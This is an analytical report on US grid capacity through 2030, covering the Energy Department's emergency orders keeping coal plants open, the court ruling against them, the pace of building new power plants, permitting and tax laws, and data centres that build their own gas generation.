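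The department used this power for 39 events between 2000 and October 1, 2026, and 23 of them were storms, heat waves or other weather, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. It issued several such orders during Winter Storm Fern. Using the power repeatedly to cancel planned retirements is new.

A federal order to keep a coal plant open requires the owner to have it staffed, fuelled and ready to run. The grid operator runs it only when it is needed or cheaper than the alternatives. The owner can recover the cost from electricity customers at a rate that FERC approves.

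### The J.H. Campbell plant

Campbell is a 64-year-old coal plant on Lake Michigan. Its capacity is 1,407 MW according to Utility Dive, though other published figures range from 1,331 to 1,560 MW. Its owner, Consumers Energy, spent several years preparing to close it on May 31, 2025, and replace it with other plants. According to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), Michigan's utility commission and MISO approved the plan after finding that the replacements would be cheaper and cleaner and would more than make up for the lost generation. Eight days before the closing date, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay open. It has issued six more orders since.

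| Order | Issued | In effect until |
|---|---|---|
| First | May 23, 2025 | August 2025 |
| Second | August 20, 2025 | November 2025 |
| Third | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| Fourth | February 17, 2026 | May 18, 2026 |
| Fifth | May 19, 2026 | August 16, 2026 |
| Sixth | August 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Seventh | November 13, 2026 | February 12, 2027 |

The department's evidence has changed over time. For the early renewals, it cited MISO's grid alerts on at least 40 of 69 days in the summer of 2025 and a survey projecting a deficit of 1.4 GW in 2027 and 8.2 GW in 2030, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders*. Many of MISO's alerts are early warnings for plant owners to be ready, so they don't show that the region was about to run short. The survey has also been superseded by its 2026 edition, in which utilities' plans produced a surplus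 of at least 4.6 GW for the year beginning in June 2027.

NERC lowered MISO's risk rating from elevated in summer 2025 to normal in summer 2026. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) argues that the orders did not contribute to this improvement. The Energy Department instead bases its case for the seventh order on the joint FERC and NERC review of the winter storms.

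Campbell ran during those storms. A department spokeswoman said it supplied more than 650 MW every day from January 21 to February 1, and that the emergency orders had "likely saved hundreds of lives", according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026), from the environmental law group Earthjustice, argues that nobody needed the plant's electricity at any point in the year.

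Both claims go too far. MISO was buying emergency power from PJM on January 24, so another 650 MW was useful that day. Without Campbell, though, MISO would probably have bought more from its neighbours or asked some customers to use less. The department can't credit Campbell with preventing a blackout unless it shows that those steps would have failed.

### What Campbell costs and who pays

By June 2026 the orders had cost Consumers Energy more than $248 million, or $642,000 a day, according to Earthjustice, which took the figure from the company's financial filings. By November the company had spent more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

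FERC has let MISO spread the cost over customers in its northern and central states, including many who never bought power from Campbell. When the court ruled in September, FERC had still not settled disputes over recovering and dividing these costs. Pete Wyckoff, a Minnesota energy official, summed up the state's view as "This is nuts", according to Utility Dive. But $300 million shared equally among all 45 million people in MISO's territory would be less than $7 each.

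Consumers Energy joined the court case to protect its right to recover its costs. As long as customers pay those costs, the company has little financial reason to fight the orders. Its customers and the states have much more reason to.

### The other plants

The table lists all seven plants, with dates mainly from the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) and its announcements.

| Plant | Rated capacity | Planned closing | Latest order ends |
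|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | 1,407 MW | May 2025 | February 12, 2027 |
| Schahfer, two units, Indiana | 847 MW | End of 2025 | December 18, 2026 |
| Eddystone, two units, Pennsylvania (gas and oil) | 760 MW | May 2025 | February 2027 |
| Centralia, one unit, Washington | 730 MW | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
| Stanton, one unit, Florida | about 450 MW | June 2026 | February 28, 2027 |
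| Craig, one unit, Colorado | 427 MW | End of 2025 | December 25, 2026 |
| Culley, one unit, Indiana | 104 MW | End of 2025 | December 18, 2026 |

Several of these plants have contributed little or nothing. Of the six under orders by the end of 2025, two generated no electricity in the first quarter of 2026 and a third was out for repairs in June (Howland 2026, *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?*). RTO Insider reported that the Craig unit was already broken when the department ordered it to stay available, so its owners had to repair a plant they wanted to close. Two of the owners objected that the government was taking their property without compensation.

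Centralia was idle too, but customers still have to pay for it. FERC ruled that Northwestern utilities owe nearly $20 million for one 90-day order even though the unit produced nothing, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects TransAlta 202(c) cost-recovery plan for Centralia unit*. That works out at:

$20 million / (90 days × 730 MW) = $304 per megawatt-day

This is close to PJM's price cap, although the plant is in a region with no capacity auction. An idle plant can still be worth paying for as insurance, but only if it would start when called. TransAlta, the owner, plans to convert the plant to gas over the next two years, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Idled TransAlta Centralia coal power plant generates a natural gas fight* (2026). If the conversion succeeds, it will add more to the region's spare capacity than a series of 90-day orders.

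The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026) cites the Stanton unit's output during the winter storm as evidence for keeping it open. The unit generated 66,230 MWh in the week from January 31, an average of 394 MW. But its owner did not plan to shut it until June, so it would have been available that week without the federal order. Its output shows that a coal unit can be useful in a Florida cold spell, which is a reason for the owner to reconsider the shutdown, but it is weak evidence of the order's effect.

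### The appeals court's ruling

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. At a hearing in May 2026, the administration argued that it alone had the power to decide whether an energy emergency existed, according to Canary Media. It had also told the court that an emergency need not be imminent.

A practical argument supports this broad reading. Once a plant closes, its workers leave and its equipment decays, so the department can't easily restart it. If planners foresee a shortage two years after the closure, the department can save the plant only by acting before it closes, when there is no immediate danger.

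On September 11, 2026 the three judges unanimously rejected that reading. They held that the department can act only if it identifies a risk of substantial harm from a lack of electricity, and the risk calls for immediate action by the department instead of the states. The judges reasoned that Congress left states to decide which plants to build and close, and that a broad emergency power would let the department overrule those decisions whenever it preferred a different plant. They called section 202(c) "a narrow, last-resort backstop". They therefore answered the practical argument by saying that Michigan and MISO had already considered the risk of a future shortage and arranged replacements.

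The ruling cancelled only the first order, which had expired a year earlier, and the department issued the seventh two months after the ruling. States disagree about the ruling. A coalition led by West Virginia asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (Howland, 2026) reported on December 8 that the court had rejected the department's attempt to reverse the ruling.

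Opponents have also challenged the orders for other plants, including Schahfer, Centralia and Stanton. Each order has its own evidence, so the Campbell ruling does not automatically settle these cases. The department's case is probably strongest where a grid operator is missing its reserve target and the state has no replacement ready. PJM is missing its target, but Eddystone is the only one of the seven plants there. The orders for four plants expire in December, so the department must decide by then whether to renew them under the court's stricter test.

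### The Energy Department's July 2025 forecast

The Department of Energy bases its wider argument for keeping old plants open on its *Resource Adequacy Report* of July 2025. The report's best-known finding is that blackouts could become 100 times more likely by 2030 (Utility Dive, *Reliability*). The department cited the report again when it renewed the Indiana orders in September 2026 (Department of Energy, *Trump Administration Moves to Keep Indiana Coal Plants Operating*, 2026).

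The department simulated the grid hour by hour, using weather from 12 past years, and counted the hours in which supply fell short somewhere.

| Case | Hours of shortage a year |
|---|---|
| Grid at the time of the study | about 8 |
| 2030, with 104 GW of plants closed | about 818 |
| 2030, with no plants closed | about 270 |

A shortage counted in the 818 hours may affect only one region and a small share of its demand, so the figure does not mean that every customer would lose power for that long. It is still far more than in NERC's later simulations for 2029, which show no more than 10 hours in PJM, the Midwest or Texas.

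The difference comes mostly from what the department assumed about new plants. It included 209 GW of them, but only 22 GW could run at any hour for as long as they had fuel. It counted only projects at a very advanced stage, and few projects due after 2026 had reached that stage by the time of the study. Yet it assumed that owners would carry out all the closures they had announced. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University was among the critics of this imbalance. In practice, a utility that can't find a replacement usually delays the closure, as many have done since.

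Developers have also proposed about 27 GW of gas plants through the fast tracks in MISO and SPP, more than the department's 22 GW for the whole country. Most will open in 2028 at the earliest, and some will be late, but a 2030 forecast that leaves them all out is too pessimistic.

The department's demand forecast has held up better. The department assumed data centres would add 50 GW of demand by 2030, and Goldman expects them to add 35 GW in 2026 and 2027 alone.

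The study also supports the orders to keep plants open less strongly than its headline finding suggests. Even if no plants close, hours of shortage rise from 8 to 270 because demand grows much faster than dependable supply. Keeping old plants open would avoid about two-thirds of the increase expected with closures, but the grid would still fall far short of the standard of one day of shortage in ten years. By the department's own figures, the country needs new plants or more flexible demand even if the coal plants stay open.

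### How much spare capacity the orders preserve

Goldman's figures imply a national summer peak of about 756 GW in 2025. If all seven plants worked, their 4.7 GW would therefore add about 0.6 percentage points to the national reserve margin, which Goldman says fell by seven points in five years. The 17 GW that the administration claims to have saved would add about 2.2 points, mostly from plants whose owners decided to keep them open.

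The capacity is also poorly placed to relieve the worst shortage. PJM fell 6,831 MW short in its July auction, but only Eddystone's 760 MW is there. Half of the capacity is in MISO, which had a surplus of 4.6 GW in summer 2026. The orders only cover plants that were due to close, so they can't direct capacity to where data centres need it.

Old plants are less dependable too. Spread over the year, the 2025 increase in coal-plant outages that DiGangi reported comes to:

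39.8 million MWh / 8,760 hours = 4.5 GW

The six coal plants under federal orders have a combined capacity of about 4 GW. One year's increase in coal outages therefore removed more potential output than those plants could produce at full power all year. Some of the outages came in mild months, when other plants could meet demand, so the effect at the summer or winter peak may have been smaller.

The orders may make this problem worse. Owners often put off major repairs when a plant is about to close, and an owner allowed to run a plant for only another 90 days has little reason to replace a boiler that should last 20 years. A decision to keep the plant open for five years would give the owner more reason to repair it than 20 emergency orders of 90 days each would.

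Nor is an old plant necessarily cheap to keep. Campbell's $642,000 a day works out at $456 per megawatt-day of rated capacity. At the 84% rating PJM gives coal plants, that is:

$456 / 0.84 = $543 per megawatt-day of accredited capacity

PJM proposed to pay no more than $555 on average for new capacity in its backstop auction, so Campbell costs about as much as a new plant. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not account for fuel costs and energy sales in the same way. A new plant would run for decades and break down less often, but it could not have opened in time for the summer of 2025. Keeping Campbell open is therefore worth paying for only if the region is likely to run short of capacity before the plant's replacements open.

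An extra plant can also lower the price of everyone else's capacity. Potomac Economics estimates that another 1.6 GW would have cut MISO's summer 2025 capacity price by 29%. Buyers exposed to that price would have saved roughly $250 million, about as much as Campbell costs in a year. Customers therefore have good reason to want a plant kept open in a tight market, although other plant owners would lose what customers saved. The first Campbell order came a month after the auction, so customers paid for the plant that summer without getting the lower price.

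Customers could pay more than $3 billion if the department extended its orders to every large fossil-fuel plant due to close by the end of 2028, according to a study commissioned by Earthjustice, an environmental group with an interest in a high estimate. Some of those plants would be worth keeping. PJM and the states could find them more cheaply by asking owners what they would charge to keep their plants open for several years and comparing those offers with the cost of new plants.

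## How fast gas, solar and battery plants can be built

Old plants can fill only part of the gap, so most of the capacity for new data centres has to come from new ones. American power companies added 49 GW in 2024, according to the Center for American Progress article *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act Is Crushing America’s Electricity System*. They added 53 GW in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned to add 86 GW in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

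| Type | Added in 2024 | Added in 2025 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 30.8 GW | 27.2 GW | 43.4 GW |
| Batteries | 10.4 GW | 15 GW | 24 GW |
| Wind, gas and other | about 8 GW | about 11 GW | about 19 GW |
| Total | 49 GW | 53 GW | 86 GW |

The last row for 2026 includes 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas. The SunZia wind farm in New Mexico accounts for almost a third of the wind capacity.

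Developers usually add less capacity than they plan. In mid-2025 they still expected to add 64 GW that year, according to EIA (2025), and they completed 83% of it. If they complete the same share of their plans for 2026, they will add about 71 GW that year.

The figures so far suggest a similar shortfall. Battery capacity grew by 18.2 GW in the 12 months to September 2026, to 55.7 GW, according to Voltgrid News' *US Battery Fleet Hits 55.7 GW* (2026). That is a fifth more than the increase in calendar 2025 but well below the 24 GW planned for 2026. The solar industry added 10.4 GW in the third quarter, according to an industry release in CleanTechnica's *U.S. Solar Capacity Surpasses 300 GW* (2026). That figure is the panels' direct-current capacity, which is typically about 1.3 times what a solar farm can send to the grid. The equivalent on the EIA's measure is about 8 GW, including rooftops.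 The plan requires almost 11 GW a quarter from large solar farms alone. Many projects open in December, so developers may catch up a little.

For later years, *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) counts about 285 GW planned or under construction in mid-2026, nearly all due by the end of 2031. That averages 52 GW a year, about the same as in 2025. Developers will add projects to the list and drop others.

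### Why 10 GW of solar does not cover 10 GW of data centres

Ten gigawatts of solar panels produce about 2.5 GW on average over a year, because of nights, clouds and short winter days. Data centres with a steady demand of 10 GW would use four times as much energy.

The gap in capacity is wider. For 2029/30, PJM requires accredited capacity equal to about 92% of peak demand, and it counts solar panels at 7% of their rated output:

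10 GW of data centres × 0.92 = 9.2 GW needed

10 GW of solar × 0.07 = 0.7 GW supplied

The same ratings turn the national plan for 2026 into a much smaller number:

| Type | Planned for 2026 | PJM rating | Accredited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 7% | 3.0 GW |
| Batteries | 24.0 GW | 57% | 13.7 GW |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 37% | 4.4 GW |
| Gas, combined cycle | 3.3 GW | 75% | 2.5 GW |
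| Gas turbines | 2.8 GW | 59% | 1.7 GW |
| Total | 85.3 GW | about 30% | about 25 GW |

PJM's ratings are too low for the country as a whole, because they reflect cold Mid-Atlantic winters and 40% of the planned solar is in Texas. NERC's summer assessment counted new solar at about 54% of its rated output. At that rate, the capacity planned for 2026 would supply about 45 GW at the summer peak. A record year of construction therefore adds roughly 25 to 45 GW of dependable capacity, depending mainly on the season when a region runs short.

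### Gas turbines on order until 2031

Gas plants get more capacity credit per gigawatt than solar or batteries and can run through a long winter night, but few will open soon. Developers opened 57 GW of gas plants in 2002 alone. Orders then collapsed, and turbine manufacturers had too many factories for much of the next two decades. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries now make most of the world's large gas turbines.

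GE Vernova's backlog reached 116 GW in July 2026, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. GE Vernova said in late 2025 that it would raise its output to about 20 GW a year in 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. At the higher rate the backlog would take almost five years to clear:

116 GW / 24 GW a year = 4.8 years

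The backlog is worldwide, so only some of the turbines will go to American grids. The expansion is also modest. Even if all of the extra 4 GW a year went to the US, it would add about 3 GW a year of accredited capacity. Mitsubishi said in 2025 that it would double its production capacity, and Siemens Energy is expanding too. But because of the last bust, all three manufacturers have been careful not to build for a peak in orders that may pass. *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*, published by the trade publisher Industrial Info Resources in November 2026, described new orders as strong but slower.

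The shortage has raised costs. John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra, said in 2025 that a gas plant that cost $785 per kilowatt in 2022 would now cost $2,400. NextEra is a large builder of wind and solar farms, so it has some interest in a high figure, though it builds gas plants too. Suppose investors need a yearly return of 10% of the construction cost. For a combined-cycle plant with a 75% rating, that comes to:

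2022: $78,500 / (0.75 × 365) = $287 per megawatt-day

2025: $240,000 / (0.75 × 365) = $877 per megawatt-day

Energy sales would cover part of this cost. But PJM's price cap of about $325 would have covered the full cost of the cheaper plant and covers little more than a third of the cost of the more expensive one. High turbine prices therefore explain part of the weak response to PJM's auctions, apart from any doubts about its rules.

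Solar costs less than gas per kilowatt of total capacity, with a median of $1,690 for plants that opened in 2025, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Per kilowatt of accredited capacity in PJM, however, solar costs about $24,000, compared with $3,200 for gas. Taylor and Reolfi, in a study for the Environmental Defense Fund, find that solar and wind have the lowest lifetime costs of any power source. Both comparisons can be right, because theirs covers the energy a plant produces over its life rather than its accredited capacity. Solar suits a region that lacks cheap energy, but a region that lacks capacity on winter mornings also needs another source.

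A gas plant also needs a pipeline with spare capacity. An efficient 1 GW plant at full power uses about 160 million cubic feet of gas a day. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs from West Virginia to Virginia, can carry 2 billion cubic feet a day, enough for about 12 GW of such plants. It opened in 2024, more than five years late. Pipeline companies generally build only when customers sign long-term contracts for guaranteed space. A plant that expects to run for a few hundred hours a year can't easily afford such a contract, so it buys leftover space, which disappeared during Winter Storm Fern.

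Developers are nevertheless planning more gas. Taylor and Reolfi find that fossil plants could soon make up their largest share of additions since the early 2010s. Owners cancelled only 2.9% of planned fossil capacity in 2025, compared with 4.7% of clean capacity. The low cancellation rate suggests that owners intend to build, but they still have to wait for turbines.

### Solar and batteries under the 2025 tax law

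A crew can usually build a solar farm in one to two years and a battery site in about a year, once the developer has its permits, equipment and grid connection. Companies mass-produce panels and batteries and can install them a section at a time, so developers spend far less time waiting for them than for gas turbines. Federal policy has become a larger obstacle to solar and battery projects than equipment delays.

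The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 ended the tax credits for wind and solar early. To qualify, a project must either have started construction by July 4, 2026, or open by the end of 2027. Treasury rules generally give projects that met the construction deadline until the end of the fourth calendar year after the year they started. A project started in June 2026 can therefore open as late as December 2030 and still claim the credit. Batteries keep their credit into the 2030s.

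The law also limits parts from companies with ties to China and a few other countries. The test applies to projects that start construction from 2026:

(total equipment cost − cost from prohibited companies) / total equipment cost

In 2026, at least 55% of a battery project's equipment, by cost, must come from companies that aren't prohibited for the project to qualify for the credit. That minimum rises to 75% after 2029. For wind and solar, it starts at 40%. A battery project with $100 million of equipment, $50 million of it from prohibited Chinese companies, reaches only 50% and loses the credit. This rule may matter more for capacity than the end of the solar credit, because Chinese companies dominate battery manufacturing and PJM's rating for a battery is eight times its rating for solar.

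The Trump administration has also added obstacles. Taylor and Reolfi list a block on permits for clean power on federal land, a halt to offshore wind projects, a ban on imported solar inverters and sweeping tariffs. Courts have reversed some of these measures. A study cited by SEIA, the solar industry's trade group, found that constraints on wind and solar could add $81.2 billion to household energy bills over seven years, or roughly $90 a year for each American household.

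None of this has yet reduced construction. The total capacity of large solar farms was 20% higher in summer 2026 than a year earlier (DiGangi, 2026, *Solar capacity up 20% from last summer*). SEIA and the research firm Wood Mackenzie raised their near-term solar forecast by 5.4% in December, and they expect strong growth through 2028 and modest declines from 2029.

The deadlines probably explain much of this strength. Developers rushed to start work, and now have about 250 GW of solar projects that still qualify for credits, or roughly 190 GW by the measure used for grid capacity. Finishing them all by the end of 2030 would take about 45 GW a year, slightly more than the record plan for 2026. The tax law has therefore sped up construction through 2030 at the expense of later years. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the law, warned that ending federal support would eliminate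 more than half of the capacity expected over ten years. Installations in 2026 can't test that forecast, because almost all of them started under the old rules.

About 16% of solar installations now include batteries, up from 2% in 2017, and the share should pass 30% within two years, according to *Co-located solar, storage jumps to 16% of all installations* (DiGangi, 2026). The battery can use the solar farm's grid connection, so the developer doesn't have to apply for another one.

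### The permitting law of December 2026

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA, on December 3, 2026. It mainly changes what happens after a federal agency reviews a project's environmental effects. Opponents now have 150 days to sue instead of up to six years, and a court that finds a flaw must send the review back for correction without stopping the project. Joule Post reports that only people who raised the issue during public comment can sue.

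Estimates of the time this could save vary. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that solar and wind projects with a full environmental review took 53 months to open if someone sued and 38 months if nobody did. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, put the average delay for energy projects at 3.9 years, but it studied cases that reached federal appeals courts, which are slower than most. Most solar farms are on private land and don't need a full federal review, so neither figure applies to a typical project.

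The law could matter more by limiting an administration's power to withhold permits from projects it dislikes. Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) describes the law's firm limits on agencies' discretion and its remedies for developers. The law also makes it harder for states to block certain gas and transmission projects over water quality, and requires states to decide within nine months. That could help pipelines in the Northeast.

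SEIA projects that BAAJA would bring 167 GW more solar between 2028 and 2035, along with more wind and less gas (Fischer, *BAAJA Permit Reform*, 2026). The projection depends on how much delay SEIA assumes would have happened without the law. Little of the benefit will arrive before 2029 in any case. Agencies have two years of rule-writing ahead, and FERC has the most to do (Heatmap, *BAAJA Is Now Law. Here's What Happens Next*, 2026).

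### The interconnection queue

Before a new plant can connect, the grid operator studies whether its output would overload any lines and works out what upgrades the developer must pay for. Proposing a speculative project costs little, so developers have asked to connect far more projects than they could build. When a project withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it in the queue and divide the cost of upgrades among fewer projects, some of which then withdraw as well.

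About 2,290 GW of plants and batteries were in line at the end of 2024, nearly twice the capacity of every plant in the country, according to Berkeley Lab figures that Joule Post cites. Projects that opened between 2018 and 2024 took a median of about 4.5 years from request to operation, and in PJM some took more than eight. Berkeley Lab has also found that only about 13% of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2019 had opened by the end of 2024. At that rate the queue would produce:

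2,290 GW × 0.13 = 298 GW

This is close to the 285 GW that developers tell the EIA they are planning or building, so the smaller number is a much better guide to how much capacity will be added.

In 2023, FERC ordered grid operators to study projects in groups, charge larger deposits and give priority to those ready to build. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform* that operators were carrying out these changes, but that the trade group Advanced Energy United had not yet found evidence of faster processing. Such evidence will take time because a project that applied under the new rules in 2025 would not normally open before 2028.

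How fast plants are built depends heavily on the rules. Texas added about 43 GW between 2020 and 2024, while the larger PJM region added 18 GW, according to a summary of proposed legislation from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. The committee also cites a calculation that connecting 15% of PJM's queue would have supplied the 10 GW needed to prevent most of the 2024 price jump.

### Nuclear restarts and upgrades

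Owners plan to reopen three closed reactors before 2030. Holtec first hoped to restart Palisades in Michigan (about 800 MW) by the end of 2025. Constellation aims to restart the Crane plant in Pennsylvania (835 MW), formerly part of Three Mile Island, in 2027, and NextEra aims to restart Duane Arnold in Iowa (615 MW) in early 2029. At PJM's 96% rating for nuclear plants, the three would supply about 2.2 GW of accredited capacity, almost as much as all the combined-cycle gas plants planned for 2026. Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to reopen.

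Owners can also get more power from a running reactor by using richer fuel or better turbines, a change known as an uprate. Constellation plans to add 135 MW at two Illinois plants by 2029. In 2025, the White House set a goal of 5 GW of uprates nationwide by 2030, which would require many more such projects.

### RAND's estimate of what reform could add

*What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), by the non-profit research institute RAND, estimates that removing obstacles could add 92 to 297 GW of capacity by 2030. RAND started with 66 obstacles and kept the 17 that federal action could plausibly reduce in time.

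| Obstacle | Possible gain by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Slow permits | 16–54 GW |
| Slow and costly grid connections | 65–130 GW |
| Poor use of existing transmission lines | 0–7 GW |
| Limits on backup and on-site generators | 11–106 GW |
| Total | 92–297 GW |

The total is the sum of the four rows, so it may count some gains twice. For example, a plant held up by both permits and its grid connection could be counted under both reforms. RAND warns that the obstacles are connected, and that faster permits achieve little if a project then waits for a grid connection.

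The permits and connections rows add up to 81 to 184 GW, or an extra 18 to 41 GW a year over the four and a half years from RAND's publication to the end of 2030. Adding that to the 53 GW built in 2025 gives 71 to 94 GW a year. The lower figure is realistic because it matches what developers would finish in 2026 if they completed the same share of their plans as in 2025. To reach the higher figure, developers would have to start immediately and build more every year than the record amount they plan for 2026.

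Much of the gain from grid connections depends on "surplus interconnection", in which a new plant shares an existing plant's connection. For example, if a 500 MW gas peaker runs for 5% of the year, a 500 MW solar farm could use its connection the rest of the time without any new lines. But on the evening when demand peaks, the peaker uses the whole connection, so the solar farm adds no capacity. Adding batteries to a solar farm's connection works much better, because the panels don't use it after sunset.

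The last row is the most doubtful. Its upper figure of 106 GW is about three times the Energy Department's estimate of unused backup generation, and that estimate already overstated how much those generators could help a grid. It is also more than the roughly 90 GW that all American data centres would draw on average in 2030 in the high scenario of EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026). A gain that large would therefore need many new generators at customers other than data centres.

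RAND's lower figure is therefore a reasonable target if it refers to rated capacity. With the 2026 mix of plants, the 81 GW from permits and connections would count as only about 24 GW by PJM's measure.

### A national balance to 2030

The cases below roughly compare supply and demand over the five years from the end of 2025. They assume that developers build 53 GW a year, as in 2025, or 71 GW a year in the favourable case. For data-centre growth, they use the Energy Department's forecast of 50 GW, TD Cowen's 65 GW and the utilities' 90 GW. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) projects that data centres will use 10% to 14% of the country's power in 2030, which is more consistent with the two lower forecasts than with the utilities'. Each case also assumes that demand from other customers grows by 20 GW over the five years, or about half a percent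 a year.

Retirements are the hardest to predict. Owners closed less than 1 GW of coal plants in 2025, according to Taylor and Reolfi, but NERC expects closures of more than 105 GW of all types over ten years. Assumed retirements are 10, 25 and 50 GW in the three cases. The table converts all figures to accredited capacity, counting new plants at 30%, retiring plants at 84% and demand at 92%.

| Change, 2026 to 2030 | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
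|---|---|---|---|
| New plants | +107 GW | +80 GW | +80 GW |
| Retirements | −8 GW | −21 GW | −42 GW |
| Capacity for new demand | −64 GW | −78 GW | −101 GW |
| Balance | +35 GW | −19 GW | −63 GW |

These are changes in spare capacity, so a negative balance uses up existing reserves before it causes a shortage. The middle case depends heavily on PJM's winter-weighted ratings. If new solar counts at 54%, as in NERC's summer assessment, and the region needs an ordinary 15% margin over its peak, the 19 GW deficit becomes a surplus of about 24 GW. The country is therefore likely to build enough capacity for summer afternoons through 2030, but may not for winter mornings and nights.

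About 25 GW of combined-cycle gas plants would fill the 19 GW gap, but a developer who orders turbines from GE Vernova today will wait until 2031 for them. About 33 GW of four-hour batteries would also nominally fill the gap, and companies installed more than half that amount in the past year, but these batteries would cover a cold morning better than a week of cold weather. More than half of the batteries planned for 2026 are in Texas, while PJM, which has the largest shortfall in its auctions, has had some of the longest waits for a grid connection.

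## Data centres that build their own power plants

Developers who can't wait for new plants on the grid can build their own at the data centre. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid*, published by the research company Cleanview, that a grid connection in northern Virginia can take up to seven years. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had its first chips running in Memphis about four months after site work began in 2024, powered by gas generators brought in on trucks.

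### What earlier power is worth

In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, a computing company, $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of AI computing in New Jersey. That works out at:

$17.4 billion / (5 years × 300 MW) = $11.6 million per megawatt per year

In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) use a range of $10 million to $12 million in revenue per megawatt per year. At that rate, opening a 200 MW data centre six months early would bring in $1 billion to $1.2 billion. The nine gas turbines they suggest for a site of that size would cost about $500 million. The income isn't all profit, since the chips cost far more than the power plant, but chips also lose value while they sit idle.

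In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) give a much higher estimate. They say an AI company can earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to its models, enough to pay for a $5 billion power plant in 20 days. Both articles come from SemiAnalysis, but the rental price is the safer guide because a signed contract supports it.

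### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar panels

A power plant that serves a single site needs spare units, because no neighbouring plant can take over when a unit fails. Pandey and colleagues suggest nine 30 MW turbines for a 200 MW data centre. Seven run, an eighth starts if one fails, and the ninth provides cover during maintenance. With 11 MW piston engines, the site would need 26. Developers prefer small units partly because a site with one 400 MW turbine would need a second as a spare.

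The cost per megawatt-hour can be estimated from construction prices. Suppose investors need 10% of the construction cost each year and gas costs $4 per MMBtu. For turbines at $1,750 per kilowatt, with 35% spare capacity, each megawatt of steady demand costs:

Construction: $1,750,000 × 1.35 × 10% / 8,760 hours = $27 per MWh

Fuel: 10 MMBtu × $4 = $40 per MWh

The table's figures for the other types come from the same method, assuming that engines burn 8.5 MMBtu per MWh and that batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour.

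| Type | Delivery | Capacity per MW of demand | Cost per MWh, before maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | 12–36 months in late 2025 | 1.35 MW | $67 |
| Piston engines | 15–24 months | 1.43 MW | $64 |
| Fuel cells | Weeks to install, after a wait for the factory | 1.31 MW | $78 |
| Solar with batteries | One to two years | At least 4 MW of panels and 16 MWh of batteries | At least $114 |

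Wholesale power in Texas cost about $39 per MWh in 2025, before charges for the lines. Powering a 1,000 MW data centre with turbines therefore costs up to $250 million a year more than using grid power, or about eight days of rental income. If the developer wrote off the whole plant after two years, the extra cost would rise to about $1.2 billion a year. That is about a tenth of the annual rental income, so delivery dates matter more to developers than fuel efficiency does.

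Maintenance would add to every figure. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2 GW plant made of 5 MW engines could need about 40 engine services a week. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, need new cell stacks every five or six years. Fuel cells pollute much less than engines, but at the end of 2025 the largest fuel-cell plants in operation produced only tens of megawatts.

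The solar figure accounts for nights but not for a cloudy week. In Sparks, Nevada, the developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small data centre on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. The data centre had power 99.2% of the time over seven months. A 12 MW array produces about 3 MW on average, so a 1,000 MW site would need more than 300 times as many panels.

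Some AI companies now accept less reliable power, so they need fewer spare generators. A training run saves its progress regularly and can resume after an outage. Meta aims for power only 99% of the time at many of its own AI data centres, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). That allows 88 hours of outages a year, compared with about six on the average American grid.

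Data centres running without a grid can also face rapid swings in demand, which spare generators don't solve. At xAI's first site, the chips' demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI has most of the on-site generation now running at American data centres. Thomas counted 1,498 MW in mid-2026 at its two sites, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, and Colossus 2 on the state line with Mississippi.

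| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the generators | Memphis, Tennessee | Southaven, Mississippi |
| First turbines | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 |
| Most turbines reported without an air permit | More than 30 | 57 |
| Permit for permanent turbines | 15 turbines, July 2025 | 41 turbines (1.2 GW), March 2026 |

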